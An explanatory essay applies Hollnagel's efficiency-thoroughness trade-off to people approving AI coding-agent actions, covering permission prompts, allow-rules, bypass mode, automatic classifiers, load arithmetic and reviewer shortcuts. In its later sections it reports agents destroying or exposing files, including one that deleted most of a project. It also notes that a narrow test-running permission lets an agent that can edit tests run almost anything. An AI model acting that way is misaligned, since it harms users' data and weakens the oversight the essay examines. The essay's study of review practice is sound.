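# The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in human approval of AI agent actions

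## What the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off is and where approval fits in

The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off is a principle from the study of safety at work. People and organisations have limited time and effort, and whatever they spend on preparing or checking an action they cannot also spend on carrying it out, so they have to balance the two. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who has worked on safety in nuclear power, aviation and health care, named the principle and abbreviated it to ETTO.

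People who work with AI agents now have to make the same trade-off. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as running commands, editing files and operating other software. Many agents stop at certain points and make an approval request, which a person, the reviewer, accepts or rejects. Reviewers usually have work of their own, and the agent is often idle while they read.

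### Preparing and doing

Hollnagel's slides *The ETTO Principle* (2013) describe a trade-off that people practically always make between the resources they spend preparing an activity and the resources they spend doing it. Efficiency means reaching an objective with as few resources as possible. Thoroughness means acting only once the conditions for success are in place and the action will have no unwanted side effects. People favour efficiency when output has priority and thoroughness when safety and quality do. Nobody can maximise both at once, and an activity is unlikely to succeed without a minimum of each. People who prepare too long run out of time to act and miss new events, while those who act too fast overlook preconditions and see the results they expected.

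Small savings add up when a task is frequent. In one of Hollnagel's examples, air traffic controllers at Frankfurt save about 1.7 seconds by shortening the standard wording of an instruction. Each arriving flight takes about 14 transmissions, and more than 50 flights arrive in a peak hour, for a total of over 700 transmissions. Saving just one second on each frees about 11 minutes of that hour. A controller who used the full wording would have to find that time elsewhere, and so would a reviewer who read several hundred short requests to the end.

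The idea predates the 2009 book that made it widely known. Hollnagel and Gauthereau (2003), in *Operational Readiness Verification, Phase 2*, reported a field study at a Swedish nuclear power plant of the checks that show whether equipment is fit to return to service after an outage. According to the follow-up report, *Operational Readiness Verification, Phase 3* (2004), the trade-off was one of three concepts the researchers applied in that study, which ended in November 2002. In January 2006 Vinson, a blogger on knowledge management, quoted Hollnagel's web page on the trade-off in *Failures and ETTO*. One of the earliest uses of the principle therefore concerned people whose job was to verify, which is similar to the job of approving agent actions.

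### Why a shortcut looks like an error only afterwards

Hollnagel's main claim in *The ETTO Principle* (2009) is that bad outcomes come from the same processes as good ones. As a normal part of their work, people adjust what they do to the conditions they find, usually by giving up some thoroughness. Most of the time this succeeds and nobody looks into it. When it fails badly, an investigator finds the shortcut and calls it the error.

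Hollnagel reprints a case from a 1931 accident-prevention manual that illustrates this. A circular-saw operator lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers, against instructions, instead of using the push stick he had. He had done the job that way about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all. Three of the seven steps in the proper procedure are needed only because of the stick. He used the same method for the last cut as for the others, but the outcome was different. Hollnagel concludes that such a trade-off is never wrong in itself, and that employers in effect ask people "to be thorough, when with hindsight it was wrong to be efficient".

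That conclusion goes a little too far. A shortcut can be normal and still not be worth the risk, and the person who takes it is poorly placed to tell. A record of 1,500 cuts without an accident rules out a high risk per cut, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence it is compatible with a risk of up to one in 500. At that risk, the operator would have about a 95 per cent chance of losing a thumb over another 1,500 cuts. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who has approved 1,500 commands without an accident.

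A second case is closer to approval, because the people who needed the warning had it in front of them. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review of the book for hospital staff, retells the story of a farmer whose doctors diagnosed stomach cancer. The oncologist had 35 other patients to see that day and was about to leave for a two-week conference, and the farmer wanted to be ready for the hay season. They scheduled chemotherapy before the final pathology report had come in. The report apparently arrived before the treatment began. Its first page showed the oncologist's original diagnosis in large type, and its second page gave a different diagnosis, a lymphoma, in small type. Nobody noticed, and the farmer died after five months of the wrong treatment. Seeing that many patients and booking treatment early must have caused no harm on many other days.

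### Can the principle be wrong?

If hurried work that succeeds and hurried work that fails both illustrate the trade-off, it is hard to see what would count against it, and a principle that fits every outcome predicts very little. Patient Safety Solutions raised a similar practical concern, calling the trade-off "a great concept looking for a useful application" and comparing it to PET scanning, for which researchers spent years looking for a clinical use. It expected the concept to be most useful in designing new processes, where designers can ask in advance which shortcuts people will take.

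Other critics have challenged the wider school to which Hollnagel belongs. Its best-known doctrine is Safety-II, which defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions and under which safety managers should study what goes right. Cooper (2020) criticized it in *The Emperor has no clothes*. *Safety III* (2026) disputes Hollnagel's account of earlier safety management, arguing that no industry ever relied mainly on after-the-fact accident analysis and that hospitals, for instance, do not wait for a crisis before they control infections. These objections may well be right, but someone who thinks Hollnagel has this history wrong can still accept the trade-off, since time spent checking reduces the time left to do the work.

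The complaint about prediction has to be answered differently, by measurement. For each reviewer, a team can record the time available for review, the number of approval requests, and the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses. If the trade-off holds, cutting the time per request while keeping the kind of request the same should lower the catch rate, and restoring the time should raise it again. This prediction could turn out false. If a team doubles the time per request and its reviewers catch no more than before, then a shortage of time was not what let the dangerous requests through, and extra reviewers would be a waste of money. Perhaps the request does not show what makes the action dangerous, or the reviewers lack the knowledge to see it. Even when the prediction holds, it gives only the direction of the change, so each team has to find out how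 steeply the catch rate falls and at what point it starts to fall.

The approval rate is not a substitute for the catch rate, although it is much easier to collect. If the base rate (the share of requests that are dangerous) is one in a thousand, a flawless reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of requests, and a reviewer who reads none of them approves 100 per cent.

### Where an agent asks a person

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent the goal of moving a web shop's order records to a new database. The agent reads the existing code and drafts a plan to copy the records, change the code that uses them, run the tests, and delete the old copy. The developer may then get the first approval request, a plan approval, which covers a whole course of action before the agent starts on it. Refusing at this point wastes little work because the agent has not changed anything yet. But the agent has not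 written the commands yet either, so although "delete the old copy" is a sensible step, the reviewer cannot tell from the plan which database the command will name.

The agent then works through the plan in tool calls. In each call, the model requests one operation, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or a file edit. The surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next operation. A task like this one can take dozens of rounds. A permission prompt is a request to approve one tool call. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally prompted users by default before it ran commands or modified files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The reviewer now sees the exact command, including the name of the database, but not the context, and the prompt may be the fortieth of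 the afternoon.

Users can reduce the number of approval prompts with an allow-rule, which lets a whole class of actions run without one, or turn prompts off altogether with bypass mode. They can also use an automatic check, a model or rule set that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced such a check as the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 2026. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval. Sending an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it automatically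 is called escalation.

The last point at which a person can approve or refuse is when the work is finished. In programming, the finished work is typically a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that is reviewed before being merged into the project. Some companies rely heavily on this review. According to Anthropic, research agents at Nuro work overnight and return pull requests by morning. The reviewer can see the entire change and test it, but refusing it at this stage protects only the project's code. If the agent deleted the wrong database overnight, rejecting the pull request will not restore it, and the deletion may not appear in the list of code changes. A team that drops permission prompts and keeps output review therefore needs some other barrier in front of actions that nobody can undo.

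In earlier work with the systems researcher David Woods, Hollnagel described the control of a complex activity as several loops that run at the same time. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, applies the idea to driving. The driver chooses a destination (targeting), watches the car, the traffic and the hazards and plans accordingly (monitoring), settles on a speed and a position on the road (regulating), and maintains them with small corrections that take almost no attention (tracking). Approval belongs to the monitoring loop, because the agent chooses and executes the steps while the reviewer checks whether the work is still on course. Hollnagel and colleagues rate watching traffic and hazards as continuous work that demands high attention, which is hard to give for a reviewer who has another job to do. A permission prompt also makes monitoring difficult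 because it shows a single low-level action but requires a judgement about the whole task. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, by Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, offers some evidence that connecting the loops matters. The study confronted airline crews in a flight simulator with a bird strike and failing engines. Crews that industry experts rated higher tended to move between the loops more often, while weaker crews tended not to follow up on observations from the lower loops. The detailed comparison covers only nine crews, and aviation differs greatly from software, so the study gives at most a hint about reviewers.

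### Four terms for careless approval

People who complain about human approval tend to use several words interchangeably, but the words refer to different problems, and a remedy for one can do nothing for another.

Rubber-stamping is approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. The term applies whatever the reviewer's reason. A rested reviewer can rubber-stamp the first request of the day if the command is unintelligible, or if everybody knows that a refusal would delay the release and annoy the boss. Fewer requests would not help this reviewer, who needs requests they can understand and the authority to refuse them.

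Approval fatigue is the common term, used by Anthropic among others, for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The name suggests tiredness, but people use it whatever the cause, which may equally be the shortage of time that Hollnagel described. The distinction matters because a break helps a tired reviewer, while one who is short of time needs fewer requests or more hours to review them.

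Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, and it can occur even when a reviewer is neither tired nor rushed. When the same box keeps appearing in the same place with the same two buttons and nothing bad ever follows, the reviewer eventually hardly notices it. The number of uneventful repetitions drives the decline, so the plausible remedies are to stop asking about harmless actions and to make the rare dangerous request look different.

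Automation complacency is the reduced checking of a system that has been reliable. It comes from the agent's good record, so it can set in even where requests are few. A manager who sees one plan a week may approve it with little checking because the last forty were fine, and a redesigned dialogue box will not change that. The problem has been known in aviation for decades; Woltjer and colleagues list over-trust in automation among the well-documented difficulties of pilots who manage automated systems. It is also the hardest of the four to condemn outright, since a good record is a reason to check less. The reviewer's mistake, like the saw operator's, is to infer more safety from a clean record than it can support, and the most direct correction is evidence of what the agent still gets wrong.

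## Working out how much attention each request can get

A developer who gets 200 permission prompts in a day and reads each one for 30 seconds spends 100 minutes reading. Few developers can spare that much time. If they have 20 minutes, each prompt gets 6 seconds. If four agents run in parallel and each sends 200 prompts, each prompt gets 1.5 seconds. At roughly four words a second, an adult can read a line or two of ordinary prose in 6 seconds and about six words in 1.5 seconds. Shell commands are harder to read than prose.

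Developers do face loads of this size. Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, one developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another saw no way to go through all the requests. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions run for hours or several run at once. Vorwerck was writing for Anthropic, which offers an automatic check as the alternative, but the arithmetic supports the claim.

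Reviewers face the same problem with finished work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

A team can calculate its utilisation by multiplying the number of requests per day by the reading time per request, then dividing by the time available. In the example, reviewers have 100 minutes of reading and 20 minutes to do it, so utilisation is 5. If utilisation is above 1, reviewers cannot read everything at the intended pace.

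### Why the queue grows before the day is full

Trouble starts well below a utilisation of 1. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team's attention as a single queue in which tasks arrive at random and wait for a person. With standard results from queueing theory, they express the average wait before anyone starts on a task as a product of three factors:

average wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × average review time

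Here u is the utilisation, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). If reviews take 30 seconds on average and v = 1, the average wait is 30 seconds at 50 per cent utilisation, 2 minutes at 80 per cent, 4.5 minutes at 90 per cent, 9.5 minutes at 95 per cent and almost 50 minutes at 99 per cent.

Requests come in bunches, and the reviewer clears each bunch in the quiet time that follows. At half load, the reviewer has plenty of quiet time. At 95 per cent, only one minute in twenty is free, so a five-minute backlog takes about 100 minutes to clear, and by then more bunches have arrived. At 100 per cent, the backlog grows without limit.

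An agent usually sends no more permission prompts while it waits for an answer, which the formula leaves out. This limits one developer's queue to the number of agents, and delays leave agents idle. Pull requests have no such limit, because an agent can open a new one while the last is still waiting. The queue for a central team that approves actions for the whole company has no such limit either.

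The variability factor matters mostly for finished work. In an example with invented numbers, Bartolucci and Vivo consider a task that takes an hour by hand and rarely much more. With AI assistance, it takes half an hour to review, but 15 per cent of the time an error gets through and needs a long repair, which brings the average to 51 minutes. Although this is less attention per task, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes if one task arrives every two hours, against 33 for manual work, because the occasional long repair delays everything behind it. AI assistance shortens waits only when tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour, which is close enough to capacity that the lower average time outweighs the added variability. A team that works out its own load should include repairs, because a hasty approval that saves a minute may later take the same people an afternoon to fix.

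An overloaded team can accept delay, ask for fewer approvals or read faster. Delay is often tolerable for pull requests but not for permission prompts, because at 20 minutes of review a day, Monday's 200 prompts would take until Friday. Asking for fewer approvals can greatly reduce the load. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that only about 7 per cent of chats in its automatic review mode are interrupted even once, though that figure doesn't show how many dangerous actions get through.

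Both of these require somebody to make a decision, whereas reviewers can start reading faster without anyone deciding that they should, so that is what happens by default. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that have to review AI output, would prevent this by capping what enters the review queue at what reviewers can handle. The cap would replace an "invisible collapse of review quality" with an open choice about what has to wait or go elsewhere. It doesn't increase the attention available, and if demand keeps compounding, it only delays the choice. But someone has to make that choice and answer for it, which is better than letting each reviewer quietly read less.

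### What speeding up costs

Much of the best field evidence on work under load comes from hospitals, which keep good records of how long tasks take. In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) studied two very different jobs at one large US teaching hospital.

For the simpler job, moving patients between departments, Kc and Terwiesch had records of about 17,000 trips, which averaged 12.6 minutes. They measured load as the share of porters who were busy in the hour of the trip, and adjusted for the route, the equipment, the time of day and the individual porter. When load was 20 per cent higher, trips took about 3 per cent less time. After four hours with load 10 percentage points above its usual level, trips took 0.9 per cent longer. The hospital did not record errors such as taking a patient to the wrong place, so nobody knows whether porters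 made more of them when they worked faster.

The other job was heart and chest surgery, with 2,740 patients between 2003 and 2006. Load was the share of the unit's beds in use, and service time was the length of the whole stay, which averaged 13 days. When load was 10 per cent higher, stays were about 20 per cent shorter in the main estimates, although the effect was nearer 6 per cent in another version of the regression. Again the speed-up did not last. After a week with occupancy one percentage point above normal, stays were about 2 per cent longer.

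In the surgical data, a busy unit did not in itself have a statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital, but prolonged overwork did. Kc and Terwiesch report that a 10 per cent increase in overwork went with a 2.2 per cent increase in mortality. Their formula shows that this means percentage points, which is a large effect given an average mortality of 6.8 per cent. Busy units also sent patients home early, and each day of early discharge raised the odds of death in the next 30 days by 14 per cent. Since fewer than one in a hundred patients died in that period, this came to less than one additional death per thousand.

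Porters can walk only slightly faster, but staff who discharge patients can speed up much more because a discharge date is partly a matter of judgement. An approval can shrink to a single click, so reviewers probably speed up far more than either group. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a study covering several hospitals, found that once occupancy rises past a certain point, staff can no longer compensate by working harder, and stays get longer again. Managers notice when that happens. Reviewers never reach such a point because they can always click through the requests, however many there are, so the queue looks healthy throughout.

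This evidence is all observational, and it concerns medical care, in which reading is only one part. A small experiment reported in *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) is closer to approval. Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at a medical centre in New Jersey had five experienced radiologists interpret CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They first measured each radiologist's normal pace, which averaged 10 minutes 9 seconds per scan. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at that pace and 12 of similar difficulty in half the time, at their usual workstations. The group made 6 major misses in 60 readings at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, and four of the five radiologists did worse when rushed. Five of the major misses at double speed were on the simplest category of scan, so the radiologists were overlooking obvious findings as well as subtle ones. Reviewers who skim routine-looking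 commands to save their attention for complicated ones may likewise miss obvious problems.

Sokolovskaya's team tested only five radiologists, and two of them made a disproportionate number of the mistakes at both speeds. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a criticism by Muroff and Berlin that much of the literature on this subject rests on a few radiologists reading a few scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* covers contrary evidence from a retrospective study that compared reports containing discrepancies with control reports. The CT scans with discrepancies had taken 25.8 minutes on average and the controls 25.0, a difference well within chance. But reading times varied so widely that 27 scans could not have ruled out a difference of several minutes. More importantly, those radiologists had chosen their own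 pace, and people spend longer on hard scans, where errors are also more likely. This can hide the benefit of extra time. Sokolovskaya's team imposed the pace, as a queue does on a reviewer, so I give their result more weight on this question despite the small sample.

Neither study gives a catch rate for shell commands reviewed for six seconds, and only the direction of the effect applies to approving them. Halving a ten-minute review differs from cutting a 30-second one to six seconds, and a radiologist is looking for disease in every scan, while a developer is usually thinking about the next task.

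### When reading a request pays

Overload would matter less if most requests did not deserve reading in the first place. Reading pays when

base rate × gain in catch rate × loss avoided > cost of reading

Suppose that one request in 2,000 is dangerous, and that a quick glance catches 10 per cent of dangerous requests while proper reading catches 60 per cent. Reading then prevents one extra loss per 4,000 requests. If a loss takes four hours to repair, that justifies 3.6 seconds of reading per request. A 40-hour loss justifies 36 seconds, and a 400-hour loss justifies 6 minutes. If reading takes 30 seconds per request, it saves time overall only when a loss takes more than about 33 hours to repair.

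The time counted for a review should include the extra work it causes. A developer who stops other work to review a request needs time to get back into it, and a reviewer who reads more carefully will also refuse some harmless requests, which then take time to sort out. When the possible loss is small, this extra time can easily outweigh the benefit of the review.

The base rate is the hardest number to obtain. If one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, a developer who sees 200 prompts a day meets a dangerous one about every ten working days. Collecting ten examples therefore takes around 100 working days, even if somebody recognises every one. People also disagree about which actions are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. The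 pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one 45. A tenfold error in the base rate changes the justified reading time tenfold, so the formula is most useful for comparing kinds of request, where much of the uncertainty cancels out.

Break-even gives the most that a particular improvement is worth, and leaves open how long to read. For that one needs to know how quickly reading finds problems. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each further unit of review removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The reviewer should then go on reading until another second would cost more than the risk it removes. If π is the probability that the item is faulty, K the loss, κ the rate at which reading reduces the risk and θ the cost of a unit of reviewer time, the best reading time is

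r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

and zero if that comes out negative. The threshold for reading at all is π = θ/(κK). To put numbers in, assume that every 30 seconds of reading halves the remaining risk, and measure losses in reviewer time, so that θ = 1. In the last column, three other agents stand idle while the reviewer reads, and an idle agent costs as much per hour as the reviewer, so θ = 4. The base rate is one in 2,000 throughout.

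| Loss if the reviewer misses it | Break-even time for raising the catch rate from 10% to 60% | Best reading time, nothing else waiting | Best reading time, three agents idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.6 seconds | none | none |
| 40 hours | 36 seconds | 22 seconds | none |
| 400 hours | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

Reading time rises slowly with the stakes. A loss ten times as large adds only 100 seconds, since most of what reading can find turns up early. The last column is more troubling because each minute of reading delays more work as the queue gets longer, so a perfectly rational reviewer reads less and skips more. Bartolucci and Vivo work through a case in which risky drafts become more common. Checking them lengthens the queue, which raises the probability of error at which the reviewer starts to read from about 11 per cent to about 33 per cent. Even a well-rested, conscientious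 and unbiased reviewer can therefore let more errors through when risky drafts are more common.

Reviewers already sort requests in roughly this way. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6 per cent of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they do so for unexpected requests. This is sensible, but it depends on the reviewer recognising the kind of request at a glance, and that ability is the first to decline when the reviewer spends only 1.5 seconds on a prompt.

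### How suspicious a request has to look

After reading, the reviewer still has to decide. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of decisions under uncertain evidence, gives the best rule. Let the likelihood ratio be the number of times more often a dangerous request looks like this one than a safe request does. The reviewer should refuse when the ratio exceeds

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of refusing a safe request)/(cost of approving a dangerous one)

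where p is the base rate and each cost is relative to having decided correctly. If refusing a safe request wastes two minutes and a dangerous one costs four hours, then at a base rate of one in 2,000 β is about 17. The request has to look far more like a dangerous one than a safe one before refusal is worthwhile, and a reviewer who lets mild doubts pass is behaving correctly. For a 40-hour loss β falls to 1.7. For a 400-hour loss it is one sixth, so the reviewer should refuse unless the request looks at least six times more typical of safe requests. Even without any evidence, approving such a request carries an expected loss of 12 minutes, against two minutes for a needless refusal. A reviewer who has no time to read it should therefore say no.

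This conflicts with the habit of approving whenever nothing looks wrong, and it depends heavily on the assumption that refusals cause little disruption. That is often true when the agent can look for another route, but not when the refusal stops an overnight job.

The base rate alone can determine whether it is better to stop most actions or let most through. Turan's paper treats letting through an action that ought to be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. On the test set, where about two thirds of the actions needed either approval or blocking, the best policy was to stop almost everything. With the same weighting and a base rate of one in 2,000, β is about 40 and the best policy lets nearly everything through. A threshold tuned on a collection of dangerous examples will therefore be far too strict for an ordinary working day, which is one way teams end up with hundreds of prompts.

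### Who bears the loss

So far the reviewer has weighed the whole loss against the time spent reading, but in practice the two often fall on different people. Suppose an approved command destroys data that takes 400 hours to restore, and the developer who approved it does four of those hours while colleagues do the other 396. The improvement in catch rate is then worth 6 minutes of reading to the company but only 3.6 seconds to the developer. Under the assumptions in the table, the company would want the developer to read for two minutes, but a developer who correctly weighed only their own time would not read at all.

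*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes a related argument about computer security in general. Herley argued that users who ignore warnings and choose weak passwords, whom experts had often called lazy, were being rational, because following security advice takes effort worth far more than the small and often speculative direct losses it prevents. Much of the advice would waste users' time even if they bore every loss themselves. The developer in the example is different because reading the prompts is worthwhile for the company as a whole. The difference matters because the remedy for worthless prompts is to delete them, which would do harm if the prompts were valuable.

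Some evidence suggests that high stakes do not by themselves produce careful approval. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than the other developers did. If reviewers weighed the whole loss from a failure, one would expect the opposite. The result fits the idea that patients and customers bear most of that loss, but these developers may also have had other safeguards or answered the questions differently. A survey cannot establish which explanation is correct.

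Making reviewers more aware of the danger does not look promising either. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not mean that knowledge makes people careless. But a team that circulates a warning after a near miss is giving reviewers more information, when they may instead lack time, or any reason to spend it on review. If the company wants reviewers to spend two minutes reading certain requests, it has to count that time as part of the job and plan for less of something else.

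### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts in its March 2026 account and 97 per cent in its August one. In August it conceded that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex.

The approval rate does not establish this conclusion, although the conclusion may still be true. If one request in 2,000 is dangerous, a flawless reviewer approves 99.95 per cent of requests. By that standard, Claude Code users refuse too many. A 3 per cent refusal rate is 60 times the share of requests that are dangerous, and a 7 per cent rate is 140 times that share.

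Most refusals must therefore have some other reason. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65 per cent named a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, 54 per cent a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51 per cent changes they had not requested. Only 34 per cent named a risky or destructive command. The question covered all interventions, not only refusals of approval prompts, but the answers suggest that developers usually refuse in order to correct the agent's work.

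Reviewers with almost the same approval rate can have very different catch rates. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers each receive 20,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and each refuses 600 safe ones because the agent is going about the task badly. The careful reviewer also refuses nine of the dangerous requests, and the careless one refuses only one. Their approval rates are 96.955 and 96.995 per cent, which both round to 97, but their catch rates are 90 and 10 per cent.

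The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is just as hard to interpret. Users may have grown careless between the two accounts. The agent may also have become better at proposing what people want, which would remove many of the refusals that were corrections. The rate also depends on who still sees prompts, because users who switch to bypass mode or write allow-rules remove their easiest approvals from the count.

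Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents and 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so the same users are willing to refuse when they disagree. But a plan contains many choices that a developer may disagree with, and sending it back before work has begun wastes little work, whereas a single command to run the tests contains almost nothing to object to. Part of the gap would therefore remain even if users read every prompt in full. Anthropic's trial with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of careless approval than either comparison, because the right answer was known.

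An extremely high approval rate can show that a reviewer missed dangerous requests, because reviewers cannot catch more dangerous requests than they refuse. If a reviewer refuses three requests out of 20,000 and about ten were dangerous, they caught at most about 30 per cent of the dangerous ones. Approval rates of 93 and 97 per cent are far too low for this argument to apply.

Surveys give more direct evidence. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. If anything, people probably overstate how carefully they read. Some of this rubber-stamping is reasonable, since by the break-even rule a request that could lead to at most an hour or two of lost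 time isn't worth reading carefully. But 21 per cent of developers often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without a close look, and a leaked production password can easily lead to more than 40 hours of lost time.

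## Recognising the shortcuts reviewers take

Hollnagel collected the everyday rules that people use to justify being less thorough, such as "it looks fine" and "it is normally OK". People also tell themselves that somebody else has already checked the work, or will check it later. Hollnagel warned in the 2009 book that these last two excuses are dangerous together, because each person relies on the other to check and nobody does.

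Reviewers of agent actions use all of these rules. An observer can't see a reviewer's thinking but can find signs of the rules in settings, logs and comments. The table sorts the rules by what the reviewer does.

| What the reviewer does | Rule behind it | Form in agent approval | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the request | "It is normally OK", or someone else will check later | Writing a broad allow-rule, clicking "don't ask again", working in bypass mode | Broad rules in the settings file, many sessions that start in bypass mode |
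| Checks a surface sign | "It looks fine", or someone else has checked | Approving because the tests passed or the agent's summary reads well | No test, question or comment about any particular requirement |
| Takes over the agent's reasons | Someone else has checked | Accepting the agent's choice between two workable options, along with its argument | The reviewer cannot name the rejected option or say when it would be better |
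| Watches only the agent's path | "It looks fine", one step at a time | Judging each step the agent shows and nothing it left out | The reviewer opens no file, page or record that the agent did not open |

A sign like this is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't always mean something is wrong. For example, a developer who lets an agent list the files in a folder without asking has taken a harmless shortcut.

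### Removing the request

A developer who has approved the same kind of command fifty times can turn off the prompts with one click. This shortcut is the easiest to observe because the software records it in a settings file. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of people actively using Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. About 62 per cent had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

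The 62 per cent includes anyone who once clicked the option for a harmless command, whereas the 25 per cent counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for most of it. Few of those users can have been unaware of the risk, since the start-up option that turns off all of Claude Code's prompts is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

How much an allow-rule permits depends on its wording. A rule for `git status` lets the agent see which files in a project have changed. A rule for `python` followed by anything lets it run any program it can write in Python, including one that deletes a directory. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command outright, and that another 43 per cent have rules for Python, Node and similar programs, which it regards as practically the same. Broad rules are common whichever group these percentages describe. If they are percentages of all active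 users, almost everyone who wrote an allow-rule effectively allowed any shell command. If they are percentages of the people who wrote rules, about 24 per cent of all users did.

Even a narrow rule can allow more than its author intended. If a rule lets an agent run a project's tests, and the agent can edit the test files, it can make the test command do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that asks for approval to replace one word in one file. One option is to approve and never be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who picks this option while thinking about that one word also agrees to similar edits of other files.

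Removing an approval prompt does little harm if the developer would only have glanced at it. Suppose an agent asks to run Python 60 times a day and each glance takes 6 seconds. Over 220 working days, a rule that allows these requests automatically saves 22 hours. If one request in 2,000 is dangerous, the agent makes between six and seven dangerous requests in that time. If glancing catches 10 per cent of them, it stops about two every three years. The rule is therefore worth having unless each dangerous request that a glance would have stopped causes an average loss of more than 33 hours of work. The developer mainly gives up the chance to read a request properly when it matters.

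An allow-rule also stays in force after the circumstances that justified it have changed. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

People who work in bypass mode may expect tests and code review to catch mistakes afterwards. These checks often do catch mistakes in the code, but the harm can extend beyond the project. Zhong and colleagues found that it reached system files, personal files or passwords outside the project in 42 per cent of the cases where they could establish the scope. Where they could establish whether the damage was reversible, it was beyond recovery in 40 per cent of cases and took substantial effort to repair in another 29 per cent.

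Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents that destroyed, corrupted or exposed files, or could have. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 described a demonstrated attack and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers often assigned several causes to one report. The software around the model contributed to 218 cases, the model's behaviour to 168, and user review to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without individual approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do.

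Eighty out of 290 is 28 per cent, which is close to the 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but this similarity does not show that bypass mode adds no risk. The reports cover 13 products, people choose what to report, and nobody counted the sessions that ended without damage. The classification also has no category for a reviewer who approved a clear prompt without reading it. The study is good evidence that unreviewed actions can do permanent damage, but it provides little evidence of how often human review fails.

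The 31 uninformative prompts should be treated separately because the reviewer may have done nothing wrong. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the file `setup.py` contains, and studying the prompt for longer doesn't reveal what that is. Before calling a reviewer careless, an observer can show the same prompt to an experienced colleague with unlimited time and ask what the command will do. If the colleague can't tell either, the prompt needs to be changed.

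The June figures predate the switch to the automatic check, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists as the starting mode. While that check is on, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code. Those rules stay in the settings file, however, and take effect again when the user switches to another mode. A team that has moved to the automatic check should therefore still review its old rules.

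### Checking a surface sign

Reviewers who keep the approval request usually look at something before they approve, but what they look at may have no bearing on whether the work is right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a laboratory study, following interviews in which 12 regular AI users described how they let their checking slip. One interviewee examined a system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another kept approving actions and asking for fixes without caring what the commands were, as long as the end result worked.

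In the main experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but broke a requirement in the written brief in the other two. The researchers call this last kind of error a silent defect. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions stated that the tests covered only basic functions.

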